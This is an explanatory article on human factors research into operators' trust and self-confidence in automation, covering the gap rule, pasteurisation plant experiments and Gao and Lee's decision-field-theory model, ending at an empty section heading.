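# Trust, self-confidence and the decision to rely on automation: dynamic models and their tests

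## Choosing between automatic and manual control

The operator of an industrial plant can often let an automatic controller set the pumps and heaters, or switch it off and set them by hand. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, want to know why an operator chooses one mode over the other and what makes the operator change. Since the early 1990s, many of them have based their explanations on the operator's trust in the controller and confidence in doing the job unaided. Dynamic models are equations that describe how trust and confidence rise and fall during the work, and researchers use them to try to predict when the operator will switch between automatic and manual control.

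Engineers call the operator's job supervisory control. In Thomas Sheridan's strict definition, quoted in the article *Supervisory control*, one or more people program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop. This means the computer repeatedly measures the process, compares the reading with a target and adjusts the equipment, with no person in between. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) used a simulated pasteurisation plant to study how this changes the job of operators, who used to act directly on the process and now manage different degrees of automatic and manual control.

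### Reliance

Reliance means leaving all or part of a task to the automation. It is a behaviour, so an observer can record it without asking operators how they feel, for example by noting that the controller ran the pump for forty minutes of the last hour. An operator who distrusts the controller but leaves it on, perhaps because something else in the plant needs attention, is still relying on it. Reliance also comes in degrees, since a plant may have several controllers, each with several modes. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, acknowledges these degrees but treats reliance as either on or off to keep the discussion manageable. The simplest models also treat it as on or off.

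People over-rely on automation when they leave it a task it is not good enough for, and under-rely on it when they do by hand what it would do better. Many authors call these "misuse" and "disuse". Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected the automatic controllers and so lost part of their benefit.

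In research on alarms, "reliance" has a narrower meaning. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) separates two responses to a warning system, compliance and reliance. A person complies by acting when the alarm sounds, and relies by taking no action while it is silent. A nurse who has heard too many false alarms may comply little, no longer hurrying to the bedside when the monitor beeps, yet still rely heavily on its silence as a sign that the patient is well. A pump controller acts on the process itself and gives the operator no warning to obey, so "reliance" there covers the whole handover of control.

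### Trust, self-confidence and capability

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone reach their goals in a situation that is uncertain and leaves that person vulnerable. Both conditions are essential to the definition. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, point out that when nothing is at risk, or when the person already knows how the machine will perform, certainty and control replace trust. They also treat trust as something researchers have to infer, since no instrument measures it directly. Researchers usually ask people to rate their trust.

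Other writers have used "trust" to mean a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See defined it as an attitude for a practical reason. Many things affect whether an operator uses a controller, such as workload and self-confidence. If trust meant using the controller, all those influences would count as trust, and trust could no longer help explain why operators use it.

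An operator can base trust on what the automation has done so far (its performance), how it works (its process) or what its designers built it for (its purpose). A new operator who has read the manual but never seen the controller run may already trust it a good deal because of its purpose. The dynamic models deal mostly with performance, the basis most likely to change from minute to minute.

Self-confidence is a person's current confidence in doing a given task by hand. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, describe it as a state that changes from moment to moment, unlike self-efficacy, which they call an enduring personality trait. Not all psychologists use "self-efficacy" that way. Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, use it for a person's sense that they can carry out a particular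 behaviour, and they expect experience to revise it, so their meaning is rather close to Gao and Lee's self-confidence. For the models, the important difference is time scale. An operator with a lasting belief in their own competence can still lose confidence within minutes of ruining a batch.

Trust and self-confidence both concern capability, which is how well the automation or the person can do the task at a given time. A fault is a disturbance that lowers the capability of automatic or manual control, and researchers often introduce faults on purpose in experiments. Believed capability is the person's estimate of capability, which can be out of date or wrong. If a sensor fails at 10:00 and the operator notices at 10:20, believed capability is too high for those twenty minutes. Gao and Lee concede that a single number is a crude measure of capability, because human factors research has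 no standard way to measure it and it may be hard to estimate at all for a complex system.

Calibration is how closely trust matches the automation's capability, or self-confidence matches the person's own. Trust above the automation's capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Lee and See add two finer measures, resolution and temporal specificity. Resolution is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Temporal specificity is high when trust follows the automation's capability from moment to moment, and low when it reflects only the long-run average.

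An operator whose trust is well calibrated can still choose badly if their self-confidence is not. Suppose the controller's capability is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the operator's is 0.5, so that automatic control is slightly better. An operator with trust of 0.6 but self-confidence of 0.7 will probably take over and do worse. Another operator, with trust of 0.9 and self-confidence of 0.8, overrates both but correctly leaves the controller on, because the two errors cancel out.

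### From belief to behaviour

The models take their overall structure from social psychology. Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen proposed in the 1970s that beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. Lee and See used this chain to sort out the competing definitions of trust, and Gao and Lee turned it into a quantitative model.

| Step in the chain | In the plant | Quantity in Gao and Lee's model |
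|---|---|---|
| Belief | The operator thinks the controller has been holding the temperature well | Believed capability of automatic and of manual control |
| Attitude | The operator trusts the controller and feels more or less sure of working by hand | Trust and self-confidence |
| Intention | The operator leans towards one mode | Preference, which is trust minus self-confidence |
| Behaviour | The operator leaves the controller on or switches it off | Reliance |

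Ajzen and colleagues allow the beliefs at the start of the chain to be inaccurate, biased or even irrational. They assume only that the later steps follow from those beliefs in a reasonable and consistent way. So an operator who switches off the controller in the mistaken belief that it is failing is acting consistently with the theory.

Operators may also fail to act on an intention to use automation. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but do not have time to engage it, and cases where engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A researcher who recorded only whether the automation was on would attribute both to distrust.

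Gao and Lee's model does not follow the original theory exactly. In that theory, an intention depends on the person's attitude towards the act, what other people seem to expect, and whether the person feels able to do it. Self-confidence seems closer to this feeling of ability, which the theory keeps separate from attitudes. Gao and Lee's equations also leave out other people's expectations, although a plant manager who wants the automation on would presumably influence an operator's choice.

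A more serious mismatch is between trust in a controller, which is an attitude towards an object, and switching the controller off at a particular moment, which is a single act. Ajzen and colleagues distinguish attitudes towards an object from attitudes towards doing something with it, and argue that attitudes towards an object predict broad patterns of behaviour much better than single acts. Comparing trust with self-confidence arguably narrows the mismatch, because the operator is then weighing two ways of doing the same job at the same moment.

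### States, feedback and the first-order update

In the dynamic models, trust and self-confidence are states, meaning quantities that carry over from one moment to the next. The water level in a tank is a state because it depends on how much water was there before as well as how much is flowing in now. Because trust and self-confidence in the models also depend on their earlier values, they have inertia, which means they respond late to new evidence.

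The models also contain a feedback loop. Operators' beliefs affect which controller they use, which affects what they see next and so what they believe. As Lee and See describe, people tend not to use a system they distrust, so they learn little about it and their trust has little chance to grow. Two operators who start with almost the same trust may therefore end up with very different levels of trust if the small difference leads one to switch the automation on and the other to leave it off.

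How hard the trap is to escape depends on what the operator can see. In Gao and Lee's examples, an air traffic controller can see how well the radar is working even while disregarding it, but people can see how well a photocopier's sorting function works only when they use it. Hidden performance is the performance of an automatic or manual mode of control that people can observe only while that mode is in use. Manual control can have it because an operator who never takes over gets no new evidence of their own skill.

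The usual equation for a state with inertia is the first-order update:

x(n) = (1 − s)x(n − 1) + s × input

Here x is the state, for instance trust, and n counts the steps, which may be seconds or whole trials. The input is the new evidence, such as the believed capability of the controller. The number s lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight the new evidence gets. "First-order" means that the equation looks back only one step. The same equation in another form is perhaps easier to read:

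x(n) = x(n − 1) + s × (input − x(n − 1))

At every step the state covers a fraction s of the distance that separates it from the input.

With s = 0.5 and a controller that has worked perfectly, x starts at 1. If the controller then breaks down, the input falls to 0 and x drops to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 after one step, then to 0.25 and 0.125. The state halves each time, so the largest drop comes first and x never quite reaches zero. With s = 0.1, the same breakdown would take x through 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, and x would first fall below half at the seventh step. At s = 1 there is no inertia and the state equals the latest input, while at s = 0 no evidence changes it.

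Although the equation includes only the previous step, the state depends on all earlier inputs. With s = 0.5, the latest input has a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, the one before that 1/8, and so on. In Lee and See's terms, s determines the temporal specificity of trust.

The equation also assumes that people respond to good and bad news at the same rate, because a rise in the input moves the state by the same fraction of the distance as a fall. A modeller who thinks people lose trust faster than they regain it can use a larger s for falls than for rises.

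### The gap rule

The gap is trust minus self-confidence, with both on the same scale. The gap rule is the hypothesis that people will use the automation when the gap is positive and work by hand otherwise.

*A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* (Williams, Yuh and Jain, 2023) calls this the "confidence vs. trust" hypothesis and traces it to a 1994 paper by John Lee and Neville Moray.

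Tesla's Autopilot can steer and hold the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. On a clear motorway, a driver might rate their trust in the system at 0.8 and their confidence in their own driving at 0.7. The gap, trust minus self-confidence, is 0.1, so the driver leaves the system on. In heavy rain, trust might drop to 0.4 and self-confidence to 0.6. The gap is then −0.2, and the driver takes the wheel. Nordhoff (2024) interviewed users of Tesla's systems for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*. Some switched the system off because they expected it to fail in a situation where they rated their own skill above the system's, which closely fits this example. Other reasons had little to do with the gap. Some drivers enjoy driving, and a few were embarrassed in front of other road users by what the car did.

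Subtracting self-confidence from trust discards how high or low the two ratings are. Trust of 0.9 with self-confidence of 0.8 gives the same gap as 0.2 with 0.1, so the rule predicts the same choice for someone confident in both modes as for someone confident in neither. The rule also requires the two ratings to be comparable, so that a 7 for trust means as much as a 7 for self-confidence.

Many models add a threshold that the gap must reach, in either direction, before the person changes the mode of control. With a threshold of 0.2, an operator using automatic control switches to manual only when the gap falls below −0.2, and switches back only when it rises above 0.2. Between those values the operator stays in the current mode, so the choice has its own inertia in addition to the inertia of trust.

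The table below continues the breakdown example with s = 0.5. Self-confidence stays at 0.4 throughout, and the controller works normally again from step 4.

| Step | Input | Trust | Gap | Mode under the plain rule | Mode with a threshold of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | Automatic | Automatic |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Automatic | Automatic |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.15 | Manual | Automatic |
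| 3 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.275 | Manual | Manual |
| 4 | 1 | 0.563 | 0.163 | Automatic | Manual |
| 5 | 1 | 0.781 | 0.381 | Automatic | Automatic |

Under the plain rule, the operator takes over one step after the breakdown begins and returns to automatic control as soon as the controller recovers. The threshold delays both changes by one step. The last two rows assume that the operator, while running the plant by hand, can see that the controller is working properly again. If its performance is hidden, the input of 1 never arrives, and there is no new evidence to restore trust.

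## The process-control experiments that linked the gap to reliance

### The pasteurisation plant

The idea that operators weigh trust against self-confidence grew out of experiments on a simulated pasteurisation plant. Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray ran the first in Canada in the 1980s, and John Lee and Moray later ran their own version. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant at the University of Tsukuba in Japan to repeat Muir and Moray's work.

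In the rebuilt plant, raw milk collects in a main vat. A pump pushes it through a heater, and a valve then sorts it by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 °C goes to the output vat, hotter milk has burned and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the main vat. The operator always sets the steam for the heater by hand, but can either type in a flow rate for the pump or let an automatic controller match the pump to the incoming milk.

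Operators were scored on the share of the milk leaving the main vat that ended up pasteurised. They also had to keep around 500 litres in the vat, because the plant shut down if the vat ran dry. The two tasks interfered with each other, since milk that flowed faster needed more steam to reach 70 °C.

The experimenter could introduce errors into the pump, its display, or both. The pump either delivered exactly what the operator asked for, delivered 10% too much, or varied at random around the target with a standard deviation of 2%. The display either showed the pump's true output, read 10% too high, or had the same random variation. For example, if an operator asked for 20 litres a second when both pump and display had the constant error, the pump delivered 22 and the display showed 24.2. Combining the settings gave nine versions of the plant, and each operator worked with all nine.

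After every run, operators marked their trust in the pump on a 100-millimetre line from "none at all" to "extremely high". Muir and Moray's questionnaire had no question about self-confidence. Lee and Moray added one in their 1994 paper, and the second Tsukuba experiment used its wording: "How high was your self-confidence in controlling the pump system?"

### Muir's theory and the first experiments

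Muir's theory, published in 1994, combines two older accounts of trust between people. She adopted the sociologist Bernard Barber's view that trust consists of expectations that the natural and moral order will persist, that others are competent at their jobs, and that they will honour their responsibilities. She took three bases for these expectations from work on close relationships by John Rempel and colleagues. These bases build on one another as a relationship matures.

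Predictability concerns individual actions, such as whether the pump responds the same way each time. Dependability is a judgement about whether one can count on the machine as a whole. Faith is a belief, beyond the evidence, about how the machine will perform in situations it has not yet been in. Muir expected these to develop in order, so a new operator would trust the pump because its behaviour was predictable, and only much later have faith in it.

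Muir and Moray's results in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) reversed the order. Faith was the best predictor of operators' overall trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability. The operators were six male engineering students, by Jieun Lee's account. The result makes sense in hindsight, because someone new to a machine has little except faith to go on.

Trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one that did not affect the plant's performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component elsewhere in the plant. Operators also watched the automation less when they trusted it more. In the last of his four dissertation experiments, John Lee later also found that operators checked untrusted controllers more often. A trusting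 operator may therefore be slow to notice a fault.

Muir and Moray's main result on reliance was a high positive correlation between operators' trust in the automation and their use of it. Operators used the automation they trusted and otherwise preferred to work by hand. But the correlation comes from six people who spent only 11.67% of their time in automatic mode and did nearly all of the pumping themselves. *The dynamics of trust* later reported two process-control experiments that compared automation with human partners. The first found a similar relation between trust and use for both, though it was weaker for human partners.

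### The replication at Tsukuba

Jieun Lee ran the experiment twice, first with twelve male students and then with six female and six male engineering students. She dropped the data of operators whose plant crashed, which left nine operators in the first group and ten in the second.

| | Muir and Moray | First Tsukuba group | Second Tsukuba group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators analysed | 6 | 9 | 10 |
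| Bonus for performance | Yes | No | No |
| Mean score | 97.3 | 93.58 | 87.45 |
| Manual pump actions | 30.13 | 26.76 | 33.78 |
| Time in automatic mode | 11.67% | 63.87% | 26.86% |
| Best predictor of trust | Faith, then dependability, then predictability | Dependability throughout | Dependability, except for faith at the end of training |

Neither group reproduced the order of predictors that Muir and Moray had found. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) reported that dependability was the best predictor of trust in the replication. The new order is also somewhat uncertain, because the first group's ratings of predictability and dependability overlapped so much at two of the four measurement points that a regression could hardly separate their effects, and nine people are few for comparing three predictors.

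In both groups, trust fell when the display was randomly wrong. In the first group, it fell from 82.99 with an accurate display to 74.93. A faulty pump had no reliable effect on overall trust, but it did affect the score, which was lowest when the pump delivered 10% too much. Trust therefore followed what operators could see on the screen, which a model that computes trust from the plant's output alone would miss.

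Use of the automatic pump differed greatly between the studies. Jieun Lee suggests that people are more used to automation now than they were in the 1980s, and that early difficulty with the manual pump undermined self-confidence. After first encountering the automatic controller, nine of the second group's twelve students said they had no confidence that they understood the pump completely. Ten of the eleven students she asked wanted to use the automatic controller, but six of the eleven later ran the plant by hand. A few switched to manual control when the main experiment began, failed several times in a row, and went back to the automatic pump while rating their trust in it very low. That fits the gap rule if their self-confidence had fallen even lower than their trust.

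The evidence that the groups differ is weaker than the reported statistics suggest. Jieun Lee compared the two Tsukuba groups' use of automation with a t-test, which divides a difference by its uncertainty, and got a very large value of 31.98. The test treated the nine versions of the plant as the sample, and average use hardly varied between versions. Use varied much more between people, with standard deviations of about 45 percentage points. With operators as the sample, t is roughly 1.8, below the usual cut-off of about 2.1 for statistical significance. There was also no bonus, and operators with nothing at stake may not be trusting the pump in Lee and See's sense at all.

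### Trust as a time series

Muir and Moray mostly compared average levels of trust, whereas Lee and Moray wanted to know how trust changes from one trial to the next. Their plant pasteurised orange juice, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, and operators rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. Operators could set each of the three controllers, for two pumps and a heater, to automatic or manual.

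*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that operators in the 1992 experiment completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and that a pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose gradually while the pump was reliable and fell steeply after each fault. Jieun Lee adds that trust began to recover even while a fault continued, but did not return to its earlier level.

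Lee and Moray modelled trust as a function of its previous value, the plant's output and the occurrence of faults. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) gives part of the equation:

Trust(t) = φ1 × Trust(t − 1) + A1 × Performance(t)

Here t is the trial number, φ1 sets how much trust carries over from the previous trial, and A1 sets how strongly trust responds to current performance. This is close to the first-order update, with φ1 in place of 1 − s, but A1 does not have to equal s, so φ1 and A1 can be estimated separately from the data.

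Faults have their own term in the model because they can lower trust without lowering output. An operator who notices that a pump delivers too much can lower its setting and still get a good score, but will probably trust the pump less afterwards.

Because of the carry-over, a fault in one trial also affects later trials, as John Lee observed for both transient and continuous faults. If the fault persists, each trial adds a new loss to what remains of the earlier ones.

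### From the gap to the use of automatic control

The way operators responded to faults in 1992 led Lee and Moray to propose that trust was only half of the explanation, and that the choice of mode also depended on confidence in working by hand. In their 1994 paper they found that use of the automatic controllers correlated strongly with trust minus self-confidence, and extended the model accordingly. The equation, as Williams and colleagues give it, is:

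% automatic(t) = φ1 × % automatic(t − 1) + A1 × (trust − self-confidence)(t) + A2 × individual bias + a(t)

The left-hand side is the percentage of automatic control on trial t. The first term on the right carries over part of the previous trial's percentage, and φ1 is now the inertia of use instead of trust. The second term is the gap multiplied by a weight, A1. The third is a person's constant tendency towards manual operation, regardless of the current gap. The last, a(t), is random fluctuation from trial to trial.

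An example with invented numbers shows how the terms work together. Let φ1 be 0.5, let each point of the gap add 10 percentage points, and let the operator's bias add a constant 20. With trust of 8 and self-confidence of 5, the gap is 3 and use settles at 100%, because 0.5 × 100 + 30 + 20 = 100. A lasting fault then cuts trust to 4, so the gap becomes −1. Over the next four trials, use drops to 60%, 40%, 30% and 25%, and it continues to fall toward 20%. A second operator whose bias subtracts 5 would settle at 50% with the same initial gap. A model without the bias term would predict the same use for both operators.

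The model needs a separate term for past use even though trust and self-confidence already have inertia. Switching takes attention, so an operator in the middle of a batch may leave a controller as it is even after losing trust in it. Habit can also be mistaken for a response to the gap. Someone who always runs the pump automatically, and also trusts the automation, would produce a strong association between gap and use over fifty trials without ever choosing in response to the gap. With past use in the equation, the estimated effect of the gap mainly reflects changes in use that habit does not already explain.

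In John Lee's dissertation, a model of this kind accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use of the three automatic controllers. These figures are high for human behaviour, but they reflect the combined effect of the gap, the biases and whatever dynamics the time series captured, so they do not show how much the gap alone explains.

Another experiment in the dissertation used different faults, and the model still described operators' use of automation. The experiment also showed that operators' individual biases corresponded to their general attitudes towards automation. This correspondence is reassuring because a bias term estimated from the same data as the rest of the model might only capture whatever the gap fails to explain.

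### All or nothing

The equation is linear, so each extra point of the gap adds the same amount of automatic control, but actual use followed an S-shaped curve. Use stayed near zero when self-confidence was well above trust, rose steeply in the middle, and leveled off near 100% when trust was well above self-confidence. Gao and Lee list a nonlinear relation between trust and reliance among the consistent findings that a model should reproduce.

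The curve is S-shaped because operators mostly chose fully automatic or fully manual control. A linear equation can predict impossible values, below 0% or above 100%. In the invented example, it would predict that the second operator's use falls towards −30% after the fault.

The curve for a group can be smooth even if every individual switches abruptly. If ten operators each switch from fully manual to fully automatic control at a particular gap, two at −2, six at 0 and two at +2, average automatic use is 0% at a gap of −3, 20% at −1, 80% at +1 and 100% at +3. Yet no operator ever runs the pump automatically 80% of the time. A curve fitted to the averages would predict any one operator's behaviour poorly unless it allowed for individual biases.

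The Tsukuba data include an example of this. When the second group worked with an accurate pump and an accurate display, the mean time in automatic mode was 30%, with a standard deviation of 48.30 points. That is the largest standard deviation possible for ten people with a mean of 30%, and it means that three people used automatic mode all the time and seven never used it. In the first group, three of the nine operators never used the automatic pump and three used it exclusively.

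In the first Tsukuba group, the correlation between trust and use was 0.31 over 324 runs. But six operators never changed what they did, so most of the correlation must reflect differences between operators, not changes in each operator's behaviour. In the second group, the correlation was 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The second group also rated self-confidence, which allows a rough check of the gap rule. Jieun Lee sorted 90 cases (ten operators, each with nine versions of the plant) by the sign of the gap.

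| Gap | Cases | Time in automatic mode | Manual pump actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (trust higher) | 33 | 31.47% | 19.39 |
| Negative (self-confidence higher) | 49 | 25.27% | 45.41 |
| Zero | 8 | 17.59% | 21.88 |

The difference is in the predicted direction but very small. Taken literally, the gap rule predicts nearly 100% in the first row and nearly 0% in the second. Operators with a positive gap still ran the pump by hand more than two-thirds of the time, which suggests a strong bias towards manual control in this group. Trust and self-confidence also tended to rise and fall together (correlation 0.59 during the experiment), and the gap does not change when both rise by the same amount.

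### Riley on risk and workload

Victor Riley studied the same choice in the 1990s and put less weight on trust. Jieun Lee cites his 1994 work to say that risk and mental workload may affect the choice between automatic and manual control more than trust does, and lists his 1996 work among the studies that found self-confidence to matter. Lee and See cite Riley, and Lee and Moray, when they name workload, situation awareness and self-confidence as separate influences on behaviour. Riley's results therefore support including self-confidence in a model, but they also suggest that subtracting it from trust leaves out much of what affects the choice.

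Riley also defined trust differently, as the operator's estimate of the probability that the automation's next action will be correct. In Lee and See's terms that is a belief, which comes before an attitude. This definition has a practical advantage for the gap rule, because it allows trust and self-confidence to be measured in a common unit, which ratings of them lack. If an operator gives the controller a 90% chance of getting the next action right and themselves an 80% chance, the gap is 10 percentage points.

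Risk also matters, because errors differ in their consequences as well as their probability. An operator might reasonably take over from a controller that is right more often than they are, if its rare errors ruin a whole batch and manual errors waste only a few litres.

### When the operators gave their ratings

In Lee and Moray's 1992 study, operators rated their trust at the end of each trial. The 1994 question about self-confidence was in the past tense, which suggests that it was also asked at the end. The equation uses the gap from each trial to explain automatic control during that same trial. If the ratings came at the end, the operator had already made the choices that the gap is supposed to predict.

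The operators' choice of mode could then have influenced their ratings. Someone who has just controlled a pump by hand for a whole trial and done well has good reason to report more self-confidence than before. Operators may also want to appear consistent, and so rate their trust low after a trial in which they avoided the automation. Either process would produce a strong association between the gap and use of the automation, even if the gap never guided a decision. A stricter test would be whether the gap rated after one trial predicts a change of mode on the next, controlling for past use.

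Faults make the direction of influence harder still to establish. The experimenters controlled the faults, so there is experimental evidence that faults lower trust, but not that lower trust makes operators take over. An operator who sees the pump delivering the wrong amount may take over to fix the problem and report lower trust afterwards, in which case the fault caused both. A false display on an accurate pump comes closer to changing trust alone. At Tsukuba, a randomly wrong display of this kind cut mean trust by about 9 points in each group, but time in automatic mode fell only from 64.40% to 63.37% in the first group and from 30.00% to 25.80% in the second. Gao and Lee describe the time-series models as primarily statistical models fitted to data, and built their own feedback model partly to supply the psychological mechanism that those models do not specify.

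## A feedback model from perceived performance to a change of control

Gao and Lee borrowed that mechanism from decision field theory, which describes how a person's preference wavers during deliberation until it is strong enough to act on. They adapted it to operators who choose repeatedly between the same two modes, and whose last choice affects what they see before the next one. Their model links what the operator sees of each mode to a change of control, using a few equations simple enough to work out by hand.

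### Decision field theory

The psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend developed decision field theory around 1990. *Decision Field Theory* (Busemeyer and Townsend, 1993) applied it to choices with uncertain outcomes. *Survey of decision field theory* (Busemeyer and Diederich, 2002) traces the name to Kurt Lewin's "field theory" of personality, which dealt with inner conflict.

People are less consistent than many older theories of choice imply. These theories give each option a fixed value and predict that people always take the better one. *Decision Field Theory*, Panchal's lecture slides on the 1993 paper, describes an experiment that varied the prize in a gamble. As the prize grew, the probability that people accepted the gamble rose gradually, whereas fixed values would make it jump from zero to one. People also take longer to choose when their preference is weak, and hurrying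 them can change what they choose.

Gao and Lee explain the theory with an operator who must pick a mode without knowing whether a fault will affect the automatic controller or the manual controls. The payoffs are arbitrary, and the same figures appear in Panchal's account of the 1993 theory:

| | Fault in the automatic controller | Fault in the manual controls |
|---|---|---|
| Choose automatic | −500 | 500 |
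| Choose manual | 200 | −200 |

An operator who thinks about a fault in the automatic controller sees an advantage of 700 for manual control, while one who thinks about a fault in the manual controls sees the same advantage for automatic control. In decision field theory, the operator's attention moves between these possibilities from moment to moment, and each comparison adds to a running total called the preference. The operator acts when the preference reaches the threshold for either manual or automatic control.

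Suppose the operator thinks about the manual fault 60% of the time and the automatic fault 40% of the time. Automatic control is then better by 140 on average, since 0.6 × 700 − 0.4 × 700 = 140. Let the threshold be 1,400. If an operator thinks of the manual fault, the automatic fault and then the manual fault twice more, the preference goes to 700, 0, 700 and 1,400, and the operator chooses automatic control. Another operator with the same information might think of the automatic fault twice in a row and choose manual control. The theory therefore explains inconsistent choices without assuming that anyone's values have changed.

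Raising the threshold makes the choice slower but more likely to be the better one on average. For this example, the standard formulas for a random walk give:

| Threshold | Probability of choosing automatic | Average number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 60% | 1 |
| 1,400 | 69% | 3.8 |
| 2,100 | 77% | 8.1 |

Busemeyer and Diederich suggest that people set a high threshold for important decisions and a low one when they are in a hurry or care little about the result.

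The preference can also start away from zero. In one of Panchal's examples, a shopper compares a familiar brand with a new one that is better. The shopper initially leans towards the familiar brand and will probably buy it if the threshold is low. A higher threshold leaves more time for the new brand's advantages to add up, so the shopper will probably buy the new brand instead.

Gao and Lee left out the part of the full theory that explains why choosing between two bad options takes longer than choosing between two good ones.

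### Preference that settles at the true difference

Decision field theory uses the following equation for the preference P at step n, with positive values favouring automatic control:

P(n) = (1 − s)P(n − 1) + d + noise

Here d is the average advantage of automatic control, and the noise is the momentary departure from that average as attention shifts. With s between 0 and 1, recent comparisons count for more than earlier ones, and the preference levels off at d/s. A negative s would give the earliest comparisons the most weight.

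With an advantage of 0.3, the preference settles at 0.6 if s is 0.5, but at 3 if s is 0.1. Two operators who see the same advantage would thus end up with very different preferences just because they differ in s. Gao and Lee avoided this by multiplying the advantage by s as well:

P(n) = (1 − s)P(n − 1) + s × d + noise

The preference now settles at 0.3 in both cases, and s affects how quickly it gets there. Apart from the noise, this is the first-order update. Gao and Lee chose it because they assumed that, given enough time, an operator's preference reflects the true difference between the two modes. This is fairly generous to operators, because it rules out a lasting bias once they can observe both modes.

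This first change was modest. Busemeyer and Townsend (1992), in *Fundamental derivations from decision field theory*, had already listed the same form as a special case of their equation, under the name "proportional change growth model".

### Decisions linked through believed capability

The second change goes further by extending decision field theory from a single choice to a series of choices. The original theory follows a preference through time until the person makes one choice, and then it stops. Operators make repeated choices while the plant changes, partly in response to what they do. Gao and Lee point out that researchers call both situations "dynamic", and that nobody had yet applied the theory to the second.

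They linked the choices through believed capability. The model has one belief about automatic control and another about manual control, and both follow the same pair of equations. When the operator can observe how well a mode is working, the belief B moves towards the capability C:

B(n) = B(n − 1) + (1/b1) × (C(n − 1) − B(n − 1))

When the operator cannot observe it, the belief drifts back to its initial value:

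B(n) = B(n − 1) + (1/b0) × (initial belief − B(n − 1))

If b1 is 2, the operator's belief moves half the remaining distance toward the controller's actual capability at each step. An operator who thinks the controller is perfect when its capability has dropped to 0.2 will estimate it at 0.6 after one step and 0.4 after two. If b1 were 10, the estimate would fall only to 0.92 after the first step. Gao and Lee interpret b1 as the transparency of the interface, where 1 means the display conveys capability perfectly and higher values mean it does so poorly.

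The second equation models forgetting: when the operator can't see the controller's capability, their belief about it drifts back to its initial value. Suppose an operator first believed the controller was perfect, learned that its capability was only 0.25, and then lost sight of it. With b0 at 50, the belief rises to 0.265 after one step and takes 35 steps to cover half the distance back to 1. With b0 at 1, it returns to 1 immediately. Neither value describes an operator who simply remembers the last capability they saw, although a very large b0 comes close.

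If manual control hides the automation's performance, choosing it switches the operator's belief about the automation from the first equation to the second. The operator's choice therefore determines what evidence is available for the next choice. This completes the feedback loop that Lee and See had described in words.

### From beliefs to the gap

Beliefs feed into trust and self-confidence through two more first-order updates. With BA for the believed capability of automatic control and BM for that of manual control, trust T and self-confidence SC are:

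T(n) = (1 − s)T(n − 1) + s × BA(n) + noise

SC(n) = (1 − s)SC(n − 1) + s × BM(n) + noise

The preference is then the gap:

P(n) = T(n) − SC(n)

Trust responds to a fault after two delays, because belief lags behind capability and trust lags behind belief. Either delay can be the longer one, and trust ratings alone may not show which. For example, suppose one operator has a poor display but trust that adjusts quickly (b1 = 10, s = 0.5), and another has a good display but trust that adjusts slowly (b1 = 2, s = 0.1). Both start with belief and trust at 1, and the controller's capability drops to 0.2. Without noise, trust falls to 0.96 and then 0.904 in both operators, and the two remain equal at every later step. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask what they believe about the controller as well as how much they trust it, or change the display and see whether trust responds faster.

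Gao and Lee use the same s for trust and self-confidence, which they describe as a simplification. It allows them to subtract one equation from the other and obtain a single equation for the gap:

P(n) = (1 − s)P(n − 1) + s × (BA(n) − BM(n)) + noise

If the operator can observe both modes through a perfect display, the difference in beliefs equals the true difference in capability at the previous step. The equation then has the same form as the modified preference equation, with the difference in capability replacing d. This substitution adapts the borrowed theory of deliberation to trust and self-confidence.

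If trust and self-confidence adjusted at different rates, the operator's beliefs and the previous gap would no longer be enough to determine the new gap. Suppose an upset lowers the capability of both modes by 0.3, and the operator's beliefs immediately reflect this. If trust covers half the distance per step and self-confidence a tenth, trust first drops by 0.15 and self-confidence by 0.03. The gap shrinks by 0.12, so an operator near the threshold might take over even though the difference in capability between the modes has not changed.

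Gao and Lee also assume that the noise in trust is independent of the noise in self-confidence, so the variance of the noise in the gap is the sum of their variances. But a tiring shift might well lower both ratings together. The two drops would then partly cancel, and the gap would vary less than the model predicts.

In 2005, Peter-Paul van Maanen and Kees van Dongen used decision field theory to build a similar model for dividing tasks between a person and a machine. According to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, they too based the preference on the difference between trust in oneself and trust in the machine, and updated both from past performance.

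### The payoffs disappear

Gao and Lee replaced the payoffs in the original example with capability, so these equations have no separate term for the consequences of an error. The original theory takes risk into account through the values that people attach to outcomes. According to the same review, the extended theory does too, but its equations contain no such values.

Risk can still affect the model through the threshold, which Gao and Lee expect to be higher when a decision is important, complex or risky. But a higher threshold makes the operator slower to switch in both directions. An operator who fears that the controller will ruin a batch should probably be quick to take over and slow to hand back control, and the model cannot produce that behaviour with the same threshold for both changes.

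### A threshold on each side

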